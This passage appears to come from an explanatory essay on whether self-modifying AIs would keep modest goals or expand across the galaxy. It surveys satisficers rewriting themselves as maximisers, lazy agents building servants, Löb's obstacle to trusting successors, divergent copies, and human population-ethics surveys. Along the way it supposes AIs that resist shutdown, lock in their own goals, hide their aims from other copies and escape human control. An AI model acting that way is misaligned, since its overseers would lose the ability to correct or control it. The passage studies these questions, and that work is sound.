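Everitt and colleagues prove that each row holds in general. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the utility function that always gives 1 is an optimal plan. An ignorant agent sees no difference between changing itself and staying the same, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it also chooses optimally by the original utility function.

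The hedonistic agent ends up with the most easily satisfied goal possible, but that may not stop it from expanding. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, in which case it could want defences around many stars. Alternatively, it might not mind being switched off. They leave open which to expect.

The result for realistic agents is a proof, but it assumes that the agent knows what every change to itself would do. It also implies, oddly, that a realistic agent designed to change its values as it learns would want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. By the same logic, a gardener that expected further reflection to make it ambitious would have a reason to stop reflecting.

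### When no single goal is in charge

All three agents start with one utility function. The coding assistant from earlier has separate motives to tidy, to earn thanks and to learn, so it has no single function to judge a change with. If it considers deleting its curiosity, that curiosity gives it a strong reason to object, but its wish for tidy code gives it none.

Omohundro expects an AI in this position to clarify its goals first. His chess robot also plays checkers, so it has to decide how much each game matters and record the answer in a utility function. He argues that an AI has good reason to do this, because conflicting goals waste resources and its future selves will need to know what to preserve. But the AI would then preserve whatever goals it had settled on, and those may depend on the order in which it happened to think about things.

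Contextual motives make the outcome depend even more on luck. Suppose the assistant spends 60% of its time tidying, 30% dealing with users and 10% learning, and is equally likely to discover how to edit itself at any moment. There is a 10% chance that it makes this discovery while learning. If only its active motive affects its decision, it might then make its curiosity permanent and delete its other motives. It would go on to protect an open-ended goal that had taken up only a tenth of its time. If it instead accepted only changes that none of its motives opposed, it would keep all three motives for longer.

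### Can an agent stop at "good enough"?

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 that an agent with modest goals may not keep them modest. His essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considers a satisficer, an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. If its target is an expected nine paperclips, a 90% chance that it has made ten is enough.

Suppose a satisficer needs a complicated plan to reach its target. It can carry out the plan itself, or rewrite itself as a maximiser and leave the plan to the maximiser. A maximiser always expects at least as much utility as a satisficer would in the same position, so rewriting itself also reaches the target. If that is simpler than carrying out the plan, the satisficer may well do it.

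A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer whose target is nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her target. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser, who would hold out for ten and so expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

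The arithmetic is right, but the example depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. She could reach her target by deciding in advance to refuse the nine, without changing anything else about herself. Another commenter objected that the limit belongs inside the utility function. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to Sally, she expects 8.5 either way, so she gains nothing by rewriting herself. The gardener has this kind of limit. It already maximises its utility, but that utility can't exceed the value of one perfect garden.

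The two kinds of limit also lead agents to value gambles very differently. A one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips yields ten paperclips on average, so Armstrong's satisficer would be content with it. An agent that values only the first nine paperclips would consider the same gamble almost worthless.

Armstrong's general argument therefore shows only that a satisficer has no reason not to become a maximiser, which is weaker than the claim in the title. Whether it becomes one depends on how it chooses between options that are all good enough, which the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify. Some researchers are trying to design agents that do have a reason not to become maximisers. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to make the average of some quantity exactly equal a target. Such an agent would usually overshoot if it became a maximiser.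 But if the target is nine paperclips, a one-in-a-billion chance of nine billion also meets it on average, so the agent would need another rule against gambles like that.

### The lazy agent's servant

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a very lazy person who could create a servant that works much harder. The servant would do all the person's work from then on, so laziness is itself a reason to create it. Someone who merely stops when a job is done might also find building the servant about as easy as doing the job. They add in *Can we just make it lazy?* that a lazy AI wouldn't mind curing its own laziness if that took little effort.

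Suppose a lazy gardener values a safe garden at 1 and loses 0.001 of utility for each unit of effort. Looking after the garden takes 100 units, which leaves the gardener with 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Building a servant to do it takes one unit, which leaves 0.999 minus the chance that the servant ruins the garden. The gardener therefore builds the servant unless that chance is above 9.9%. If it carelessly tells the servant to make the garden as safe as possible, the servant may build outposts around other stars that the gardener would never have bothered with. A commenter on Armstrong's essay described a similar danger, in which a satisficer builds a maximising helper that keeps gathering resources after the satisficer has what it wanted.

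The lazy gardener could avoid this by telling the servant when to stop. That takes more thought, which the gardener dislikes, but not necessarily much more. The example shows how a small goal could have a very large side effect, but not how often this would happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares say their comparison with lazy people is a simplification. The deeper reason, they think, is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing it only a little and without building anything that pushes harder. They predict that training an AI to be lazy would produce only a surface habit that would not last once the AI was highly capable and could change itself. They say this lesson has come up repeatedly in research on the problem, but it is still an unproven prediction.

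Even if they are right, the prediction applies less to the gardener than to a lazy AI. The gardener can put all its effort into its goal, and the goal is still only one garden. A rule that stops counting at one garden is barely more complicated than a rule that counts every garden. But full effort could make the gardener unwilling to accept a 99.9% chance that the garden survives.

### An AI with its own alignment problem

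Peter Salib, a law professor, thinks that most AIs would be reluctant to make themselves more capable. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), he argues that an AI has the same reason humans do to fear a more capable AI, because the new AI's goals might differ from its own.

In his main example, developers reward an AI for making paperclips. It makes them by bending metal, and in training it comes to value the bending itself. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but from the first AI's point of view it is a dangerous rival for metal. The first AI can't simply copy the value it places on bending into the successor's training, because what it learned is spread over billions of numbers that it may understand no better than its developers do.

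Exact copies would avoid the problem of new training, but they may also be rivals to the original. If an AI wants to maximise the metal that *it* bends, its copy will want to maximise the metal that the copy bends. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. This would make expansion less attractive even to some very ambitious AIs. An AI that wants to own stars itself gains nothing if an independent copy owns them, so it would have to keep control of machines so far away that their replies take thousands of years to arrive.

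Salib considers three abilities: improving AI, recognising that an improved AI could be dangerous, and giving an improved AI the right goals. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest and giving it the right goals the hardest. An AI that acquires the abilities in order of difficulty will therefore stop improving itself at roughly human level until it can do so safely. He predicts that AI progress will plateau at that point, provided the AIs have a say in whether it continues.

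AI systems now help train their successors. Willison (2026) cites OpenAI's account of how its research team uses coding agents, which OpenAI discusses under the heading of recursive self-improvement. This is only weak evidence against Salib, because humans decide what these agents work on, and the agents may not have lasting goals that a successor could threaten.

Salib's pause would also end eventually. An AI with a million years to work on the problem might learn how to pass its goals on safely, but then a gardener's successors would be gardeners too. Small goals are more at risk if the AI wrongly believes it has solved the problem. An AI with conflicting motives is especially likely to make this mistake, because it doesn't know exactly what its successor is supposed to want. Expansion also doesn't require a smarter successor. An AI that can already take Mercury apart could send out simple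 machines or copies of itself.

### Why an agent cannot prove that its successor is safe

An AI might try to remove all doubt with mathematical proof. The Gödel machine, a design that Everitt and colleagues discuss, rewrites its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a serious obstacle to this approach.

Suppose a parent AI builds a successor that launches a probe only after proving that the launch is safe. The parent can't check every launch in advance, because the successor is meant to think of things the parent can't. The parent would like to rely on a general rule that any launch the successor proves safe is safe. But if both use the same rules of proof, relying on the successor's proofs means the parent is relying on its own. The mathematician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this doesn't work. As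 *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, if a proof system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then it can prove the statement itself.

To see why, suppose the parent accepts the rule "if I can prove that this launch is safe, it is safe". Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, this launch is safe."

1. Suppose L has a proof. The parent could check that proof, so it could also prove that L has one.
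2. L, together with the fact that L has a proof, implies that the launch is safe. So the parent could prove that the launch is safe.
3. By the parent's rule, the launch is then safe.
4. The parent has now shown that if L has a proof, the launch is safe. That is exactly what L states, so the parent has proved L.
5. So L does have a proof, and the launch is safe.

The parent has reached this conclusion without looking at the launch. The same steps would "prove" that a disastrous launch was safe.

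The parent can safely trust a successor with weaker rules of proof, but then each generation is weaker than the one before, and the chain eventually ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to keep the chain going, but one of these methods produces an agent that believes standard set theory contradicts itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same problem, and presents two that avoid it.

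An AI that accepts some uncertainty may not face the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with pointing out that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. This research aims to find properties that "tile". *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join the work, explains that if parent and successor both have such properties, self-modification is guaranteed not to change them. The work isn't finished, and *Coherent Care*, an essay from the same project, describes how hard it is to choose the next theorem to aim for.

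Unreliable successors give an AI with small goals a much stronger reason to stay at home than they give an AI with large goals. The gardener would refuse to build the armed outposts described earlier if the machines had more than about a 0.09% chance of destroying the garden, because the outposts would make the garden safer by only that much. The AI that could gain 100 billion stars would accept a 99% chance of losing everything.

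### What happens when copies differ

A careful AI that builds many successors may still build one with a larger goal than its own. If each successor independently has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up with a larger goal, the chance that at least one of a million successors does so is about 63%.

An AI can make copying errors far rarer. For instance, it could store its code three times and use whatever at least two versions agree on. If each version has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place, the chance that two or more are wrong there is about three in a trillion. But copies of the AI around different stars have different experiences, so reflection could lead them to different values even if they started with identical code. The AI could stop its copies from learning, but they would then cope badly with anything unexpected.

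Suppose an AI puts 1,000 copies of itself around nearby stars to look after spare gardens. Of these, 999 are content with one star each. The other copy doubles its number of stars every thousand years, taking only stars that nobody else is using.

| Years | Stars held by the 999 | Stars held by the one | Share held by the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 999 | 32 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 999 | 1,024 | 51% |
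| 20,000 | 999 | 1,048,576 | 99.9% |

After 20,000 years, 999 of the 1,000 original copies still have small goals, but nearly all the occupied stars belong to the exception and its descendants. The speed of light would eventually slow the doubling, but the 999 would not regain their share. A single mistake caused this, without any of the AIs having to reason its way to a larger goal. A distant astronomer would mainly see the result of that mistake.

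Selection of this kind can also fail. Suppose each colony founded by a probe has a chance *s* of losing interest and sending out no probes, and otherwise sends two. The number of active colonies then changes by an average factor of 2(1 − *s*) per generation. If *s* is 60%, the factor is 0.8, and one active colony leads to an average of five active colonies, including itself, before the expansion dies out. If *s* is 40%, the factor is 1.2, and the expansion can continue indefinitely. With ten probes per active colony, *s* would have to be at least 90% to stop it. If colonies differ in how likely their descendants are to lose interest, those with more persistent descendants will account for a growing share of the total, so the average *s* will tend to fall.

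The 999 contented copies could stop the exception if they acted early. After 5,000 years, they still hold about 31 times as many stars as it does. They would have to notice what it was doing, agree to act and have a reason to care, such as the danger that it might later want their gardens. Salib thinks AIs may find it easier than humans to cooperate, since they could show each other their code, and identical copies could predict one another's plans. He also imagines a few AIs working together to stop anyone from building more capable ones. Copies of a single gardener should find this relatively easy, unless the exception hides what it wants.

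Distance makes policing much harder. Nobody can catch a probe that left ten years ago without something faster, so the majority would need guards waiting at its destination. Putting guards around every star would itself require expanding across the galaxy. The majority is therefore most likely to succeed while all the copies are still around one star and can watch every launcher.

They would also have to keep watching for a very long time. For an even chance of no escape in a billion years, or ten million centuries, the risk in each century could be no more than about one in 14 million.

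## What does the human case show about reflection and large ambitions?

Nobody has watched an AI spend years thinking about its goals, but people have been thinking about their conflicting motives for millennia. Some have concluded that they ought to help fill the universe with life. Others have decided to look after their families, or to want less.

### From ordinary kindness to the galaxies

Most people think it is good when someone has a happy life. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, shows how little one has to add to this to get a reason to settle other galaxies. His main argument makes three additions:

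- A happy life is equally good wherever and whenever someone lives it.
- Its value doesn't shrink because many other people are happy too.
- Creating a happy life is good, as well as improving one that already exists.

Anyone who accepts all this has to see an unsettled star as a loss. Bostrom writes that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms". He gives two estimates of the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own. One assumes that people could live as computer simulations, that a star's resources could support 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. The other assumes that people need bodies.

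| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

Bostrom concludes that making settlement more likely matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so making it one percentage point more likely that settlement ever happens is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. An AI that reasoned this way might stay at home for a very long time to make its probes safe. But a delay of that length wouldn't explain an empty sky, because 10 million years is only 0.5% of the two billion years that earlier civilisations may have had to reach us.

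The argument also works for people who care about many other things. Bostrom says it is enough if a significant part of what they value adds up across lives. A woman who cares about her children, her friends and old buildings, and also a little about strangers' happiness, would still have a reason to settle the galaxies. She would want the stars only for the happy lives they could support, and she would come to want them by removing the limits on her sympathy one at a time, as in value systematization.

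### People who stop sooner

Other people have thought just as hard and kept some of those limits. Epicurus taught that a good life needs little more than simple food, friends and freedom from fear. Confucian philosophers argue that we owe more to our parents than to strangers. Some modern philosophers think that we should benefit the people who exist or will exist anyway, but that we have no reason to create more people. On that view, an empty galaxy matters only if it is useful to somebody.

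Other people object to settling space. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that some environmentalists, and some people who prioritize preventing suffering, might regard widespread settlement as a moral catastrophe. They might want to keep most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature reserve. But even a reserve might need guarding if other settlers could arrive.

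MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, on Earth or beyond it, who are free, happy and at peace. Many people would be satisfied with that. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a galaxy's worth of flourishing could be billions of times more valuable. But they admit that most people might not want a larger society if it didn't make anyone already alive better off.

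These examples show that reflection can end in modest aims. They are weaker evidence about what people would choose if they could have more, since Epicurus never had the option of controlling resources on the scale of a galaxy.

### What people say about very large populations

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked people more directly, through nine online experiments with 5,776 participants, mostly or entirely Americans. In one experiment, 157 people imagined adding an extremely happy person to a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. On a scale where 4 means "equally good" and 7 "much better", the average answer was 5.06, or 1.07 standard deviations above the midpoint. So most participants did not seem to be neutral about creating happy people.

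Participants did care how many people already existed. In another experiment, with 369 people, adding a happy person to an empty world scored 5.64, while adding one to a world of 10 billion scored 4.74. This conflicts with Bostrom's assumption that a happy life is worth no less when many others exist.

In a third experiment, 789 people compared civilisations that differed only in size. Each would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no shortages or overcrowding. Some participants compared happy civilisations and the rest compared unhappy ones. They answered on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger).

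| Choice | Everyone is happy | Everyone is unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

On average, participants slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion, by 0.14 standard deviations. The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people, fewer than live in many cities. Several participants mentioned crowding even though the instructions had ruled it out. The instructions also did not say whether other civilisations existed. Some participants may therefore have been choosing the size of a country rather than the future of all life.

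If an AI reflected and ended up with preferences like the participants' average ones, it would have little reason to fill a galaxy with happy people. It might have a stronger reason to prevent unhappy people from existing, because participants preferred smaller unhappy civilisations more strongly as the numbers increased.

However, one of the two expert reviews summarised in Reinstein's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* objects that the average of many moral positions may be nobody's actual view. Responses to the choice between one billion and ten billion happy people had a standard deviation of 1.99. That figure could not have been above about 0.9 if nobody had preferred the larger civilisation, so some participants must have preferred it. In an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, 46% of participants thought that "many more" than 10 billion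 excellent lives would be better than 10 billion.

The minority matters most for the Fermi paradox. In the last of the nine experiments, the share of participants who gave the answer most favourable to total happiness ranged from 7% to 16%, depending on the question. If each AI independently had a 7% chance of ending up wanting to expand, the chance that none of 100 AIs would expand is about 0.07%. This is only an illustration, because ranking two imaginary populations is very different from launching probes. But for an even chance that none of the 100 would expand, no more than about one AI in 145 could want to, and human opinion is much more divided than that.

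### Does thinking longer change the answer?

People are often insensitive to scale, which may be a mistake that reflection would correct. Caviola and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which people would pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Each person in such a study considers only one number, so the result could come from the difficulty of picturing 200,000 birds. Caviola and colleagues also cite a 2006 study in which participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. This tendency weakened when participants reflected.

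Difficulty picturing large numbers explains less of the preference for one billion people over ten billion, because participants saw both numbers side by side and one was obviously ten times the other.

Caviola and colleagues also tested the effect of reflection, in two experiments with 461 and 482 people. They told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think long and hard and not to trust that reaction blindly. Each question offered a small, very happy population and a larger one with lower average happiness but more happiness in total. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1, for the small population, to 7, for the large one. Happiness is on a scale from −100 to 100.

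| 1,000 people at 100, or ... | Quick answers | Reflective answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |
| the same 1,000 plus 1,000 more at 50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |

Reflection moved every average towards the larger population, the direction that favours expansion, but the effects were small. In the experiment that supplied the first three rows, the instruction to reflect explained about 2% of the variation in answers. In the other experiment, it moved answers about happy populations by 0.30 standard deviations. The reflective group still preferred 1,000 very happy people to a billion moderately happy ones, although the billion had 500,000 times as much total happiness.

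The two groups contained different people, so the experiment didn't track anyone changing their mind. A few minutes of careful thought is also a poor substitute for years of it. One of the two reviewers doubted that participants had fully understood the totals, and in a related experiment only 47% recognised that 4,000 people at 60 have the same total happiness as 6,000 people at 40. But the preference for higher averages remained when Caviola and colleagues left out everyone who had made such mistakes. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none, so we don't know whether longer reflection would keep moving people in the same direction.

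### When more is worth less and less

The survey answers suggest that many people's values level off, with each addition worth less than the last. In the series *Better Futures*, which includes his essay with Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes such bounded views from unbounded ones. Total utilitarianism is unbounded and also linear, so twice as many equally happy people are twice as good.

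MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value by which gambles someone would accept. If you would rather have the common-sense utopia for certain than a 60% chance of the best achievable future and a 40% chance of extinction, you think the utopia has more than 60% of the value of the best future. They doubt that many plausible moral views, bounded or not, would value the utopia that highly. They also see little reason to think that further reflection would make people's views easier to satisfy.

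A value that levels off can still favour expansion if expansion is cheap. Suppose someone values *N* stars' worth of flourishing at

*V* = *N*/(*N* + 0.000001).

The home star alone gives her 99.9999% of all the value she could have, and all the galaxies within reach add only the last millionth. But because she already has nearly everything, losing a little energy hardly matters to her either. Armstrong and Sandberg's launch would use roughly one part in seven trillion of her star's future output, and giving that up would lower *V* by about a millionth of one part in seven trillion. The galaxies are therefore worth about seven trillion times what she gives up.

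Making her value level off sooner wouldn't keep her at home, because it would shrink both what she gained and what she gave up. But risk could, as with the capped desire for stars, if the launch had more than about a one-in-a-million chance of destroying what she had at home.

MacAskill has proposed a bounded view whose limit is very hard to approach. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), his draft from joint work with Christian Tarsney, starts from the intuition that a universe with endless copies of the best life would be missing something. He compares the possible kinds of experience to places on a colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own place and a small area around it, but each further similar experience adds less light.

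His simplified example has nine squares. A square that receives an amount *x* of welfare has brightness *x*/(*x* + 1), so one unit gives a brightness of 0.5, three units give 0.75, and no amount gives 1. Copies of a single kind of life can light at most six of the squares, so the world's value stays below 6 however many copies there are, while a varied world can get close to 9.

In the full theory, MacAskill thinks that getting close to the limit would take "trillions of trillions" (about 10²⁴) of different forms of life or experience. On Bostrom's figures, a single star could run ten simulated people of each form at once. But MacAskill also suggests that getting even halfway to the limit for one form might take 10³⁶ copies of it. If each life lasts a century, a star could run only about 5 × 10³² lives in five billion years, so it would take about 2,000 stars to get just one form halfway.

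With those numbers, an AI with this bounded value would be nearly as eager to expand as a total utilitarian. It might also want inhabitants who are less like humans. In *The Saturation View some responses*, MacAskill says that a joyful and diverse future could still miss most of the possible value if all its lives were broadly human.

### Where reflection might end

The philosophers in these debates often share most of their premises and still disagree about what to do with a galaxy. Carlsmith thinks such disagreements could become much larger. His essay *An even deeper atheism* begins with the common worry that an AI's values and a human's may agree in every familiar case but lead to very different choices by someone with enough power to reshape the universe. He then asks why this should be true of a human and an AI but not of two humans.

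He borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which train you take for that stretch. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all agree that it's good to give to charity and bad to steal from the poor, but their systems diverge when taken to extremes. In Alexander's caricature, the utilitarians fill the universe with rats on heroin, the believers sing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and the rule-followers become libertarians.

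Reflection may not bring people's values back together. A false belief about the world leads to failed predictions, but on the view Carlsmith is examining, nothing outside a person corrects her values in this way. She has only consistency and her starting point to guide her, and they leave many possible end points. Carlsmith doesn't fully endorse this view. He thinks many humans would use enormous power far better than an AI obsessed with paperclips would. But he calls the claim that human values would converge on reflection a convenient and so far undefended hypothesis.

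People who disagree about values may still agree about expansion. The rats and the stone cubes would both take up as many stars as anyone could reach, and both would be visible from far away. Libertarians might expand or stay where they are. Even negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, might have to visit every inhabited planet to end it. But Alexander chose his examples because they are extreme, and many human aims, such as bringing up one's children well, have no obvious equivalent on a cosmic scale.

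What a person would do with a galaxy may depend on her weaker motives. Carlsmith notes that much of what people want is for themselves, their families and their communities. He mentions that these wants could be satisfied and more impartial values could then guide people's choices, though he regards this as unproven. If a mother owned a galaxy, a tiny part of it would be enough for her and everyone she knew. A faint interest in strangers, beauty or knowledge could then determine what happened to the rest. If she had no such interest, the rest would probably stay empty.

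In his 2025 essay on how humanlike safe AI motives need to be, Carlsmith argues that alien motives are a problem mainly in AIs that pursue long-term aims extremely hard, and that developers don't need to build such AIs. People, too, live alongside each other without having to trust their neighbours with the universe. But the AIs that could explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations have already escaped any such arrangement, so their long-term goals matter a great deal.

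### The genie and malaria

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a thought experiment they sometimes give to people who say they have no vast ambitions. The person imagines a friendly genie that grants what the person actually wants and truthfully lists the side effects, starting with those the person would care about most. They then ask whether someone could talk the person into considering a wish to wipe out malaria. They conclude that people can be lazy without being easily satisfied.

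They don't report how many people say yes, but most probably would. A yes suggests that effort and expense, rather than indifference, held these people back. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, MacAskill discusses a similar case, in which many people care a little about ending poverty but not enough to pay for it on their own. An AI that controlled a star would be like someone with a genie, because granting even its faintest wishes would take little effort and few of its resources.

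But the wish about malaria is fulfilled once nobody has the disease. The same person might go on to wish away tuberculosis, hunger and war, and then stop at something like the common-sense utopia. Each of these wishes helps people who already exist or will exist anyway, and there are no such people in an empty galaxy.

It would be more revealing to ask whether someone would have the genie fill an empty galaxy with happy people if nobody would be worse off. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* notes that studies of attitudes to settling space would be helpful. The group cites a survey in which people would create a new world only if it had roughly 100 happy lives for every unhappy one. Many might therefore refuse the galaxy unless the genie could guarantee that almost everyone in it would be happy. An AI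 that designed the galaxy's inhabitants might be able to guarantee this itself.

The wish to end malaria could also lead people to explore other planets, in case there are diseases there too. Someone who objects to suffering here has the same reason to object to it there, and would have to send probes to find out whether it exists. The probes might be small and few, so astronomers could easily miss them.

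### How far humans are a guide

People may have modest ambitions largely because their lives are short. Bostrom considers someone who cares only about people who already exist. If those people will all die before anyone can use the galaxies, they gain nothing from settlement. But he thinks there may be at least a 1% chance that some of them will live long enough to benefit, so the expected gain could be enormous. Extra wealth seems to stop helping people fairly soon today, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. Bostrom replies that future technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, which may not lose their value so quickly. An AI that doesn't age could already use resources in this way.

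People also have little power to change themselves. A philosopher who accepts every step of Bostrom's argument still gets hungry, bored and homesick, and she can't delete these feelings to spend more time on the galaxies, so her conclusions have only a limited effect on her life. An AI that could edit its motives might act on its conclusions much more fully. That would make an ambitious AI more dangerous, but an AI that agreed with Epicurus could use the same ability to remove any restlessness it had left.

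Other people restrain us too. Carlsmith points out that, because of checks and balances, we haven't had to find out what our neighbours would do with unlimited power. MacAskill tells Wiblin that rebellions are rare in rich democracies partly because comfortable people have a lot to lose and little to gain. He and Wiblin also discuss how powerful people stop hearing the disagreement that would improve their ideas. The worst dictators show that some human ambitions grow when nobody can resist them, though they are not a fair sample of humanity, since ruthless people are more likely to reach the top. An AI that had outlived its makers might have no one to resist or correct it, unless it had built others like itself.

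Finally, people share bodies, genes, brains and much of their upbringing, so their conclusions are not independent evidence of what reflection does. If nearly all of them became content with a small life, the cause might be something particular to our species. An AI trained on human writing might inherit part of it, but one built by another species would not. Human conclusions also probably vary less than those of all minds that could reflect, and they already range from staying at home to filling the galaxies.
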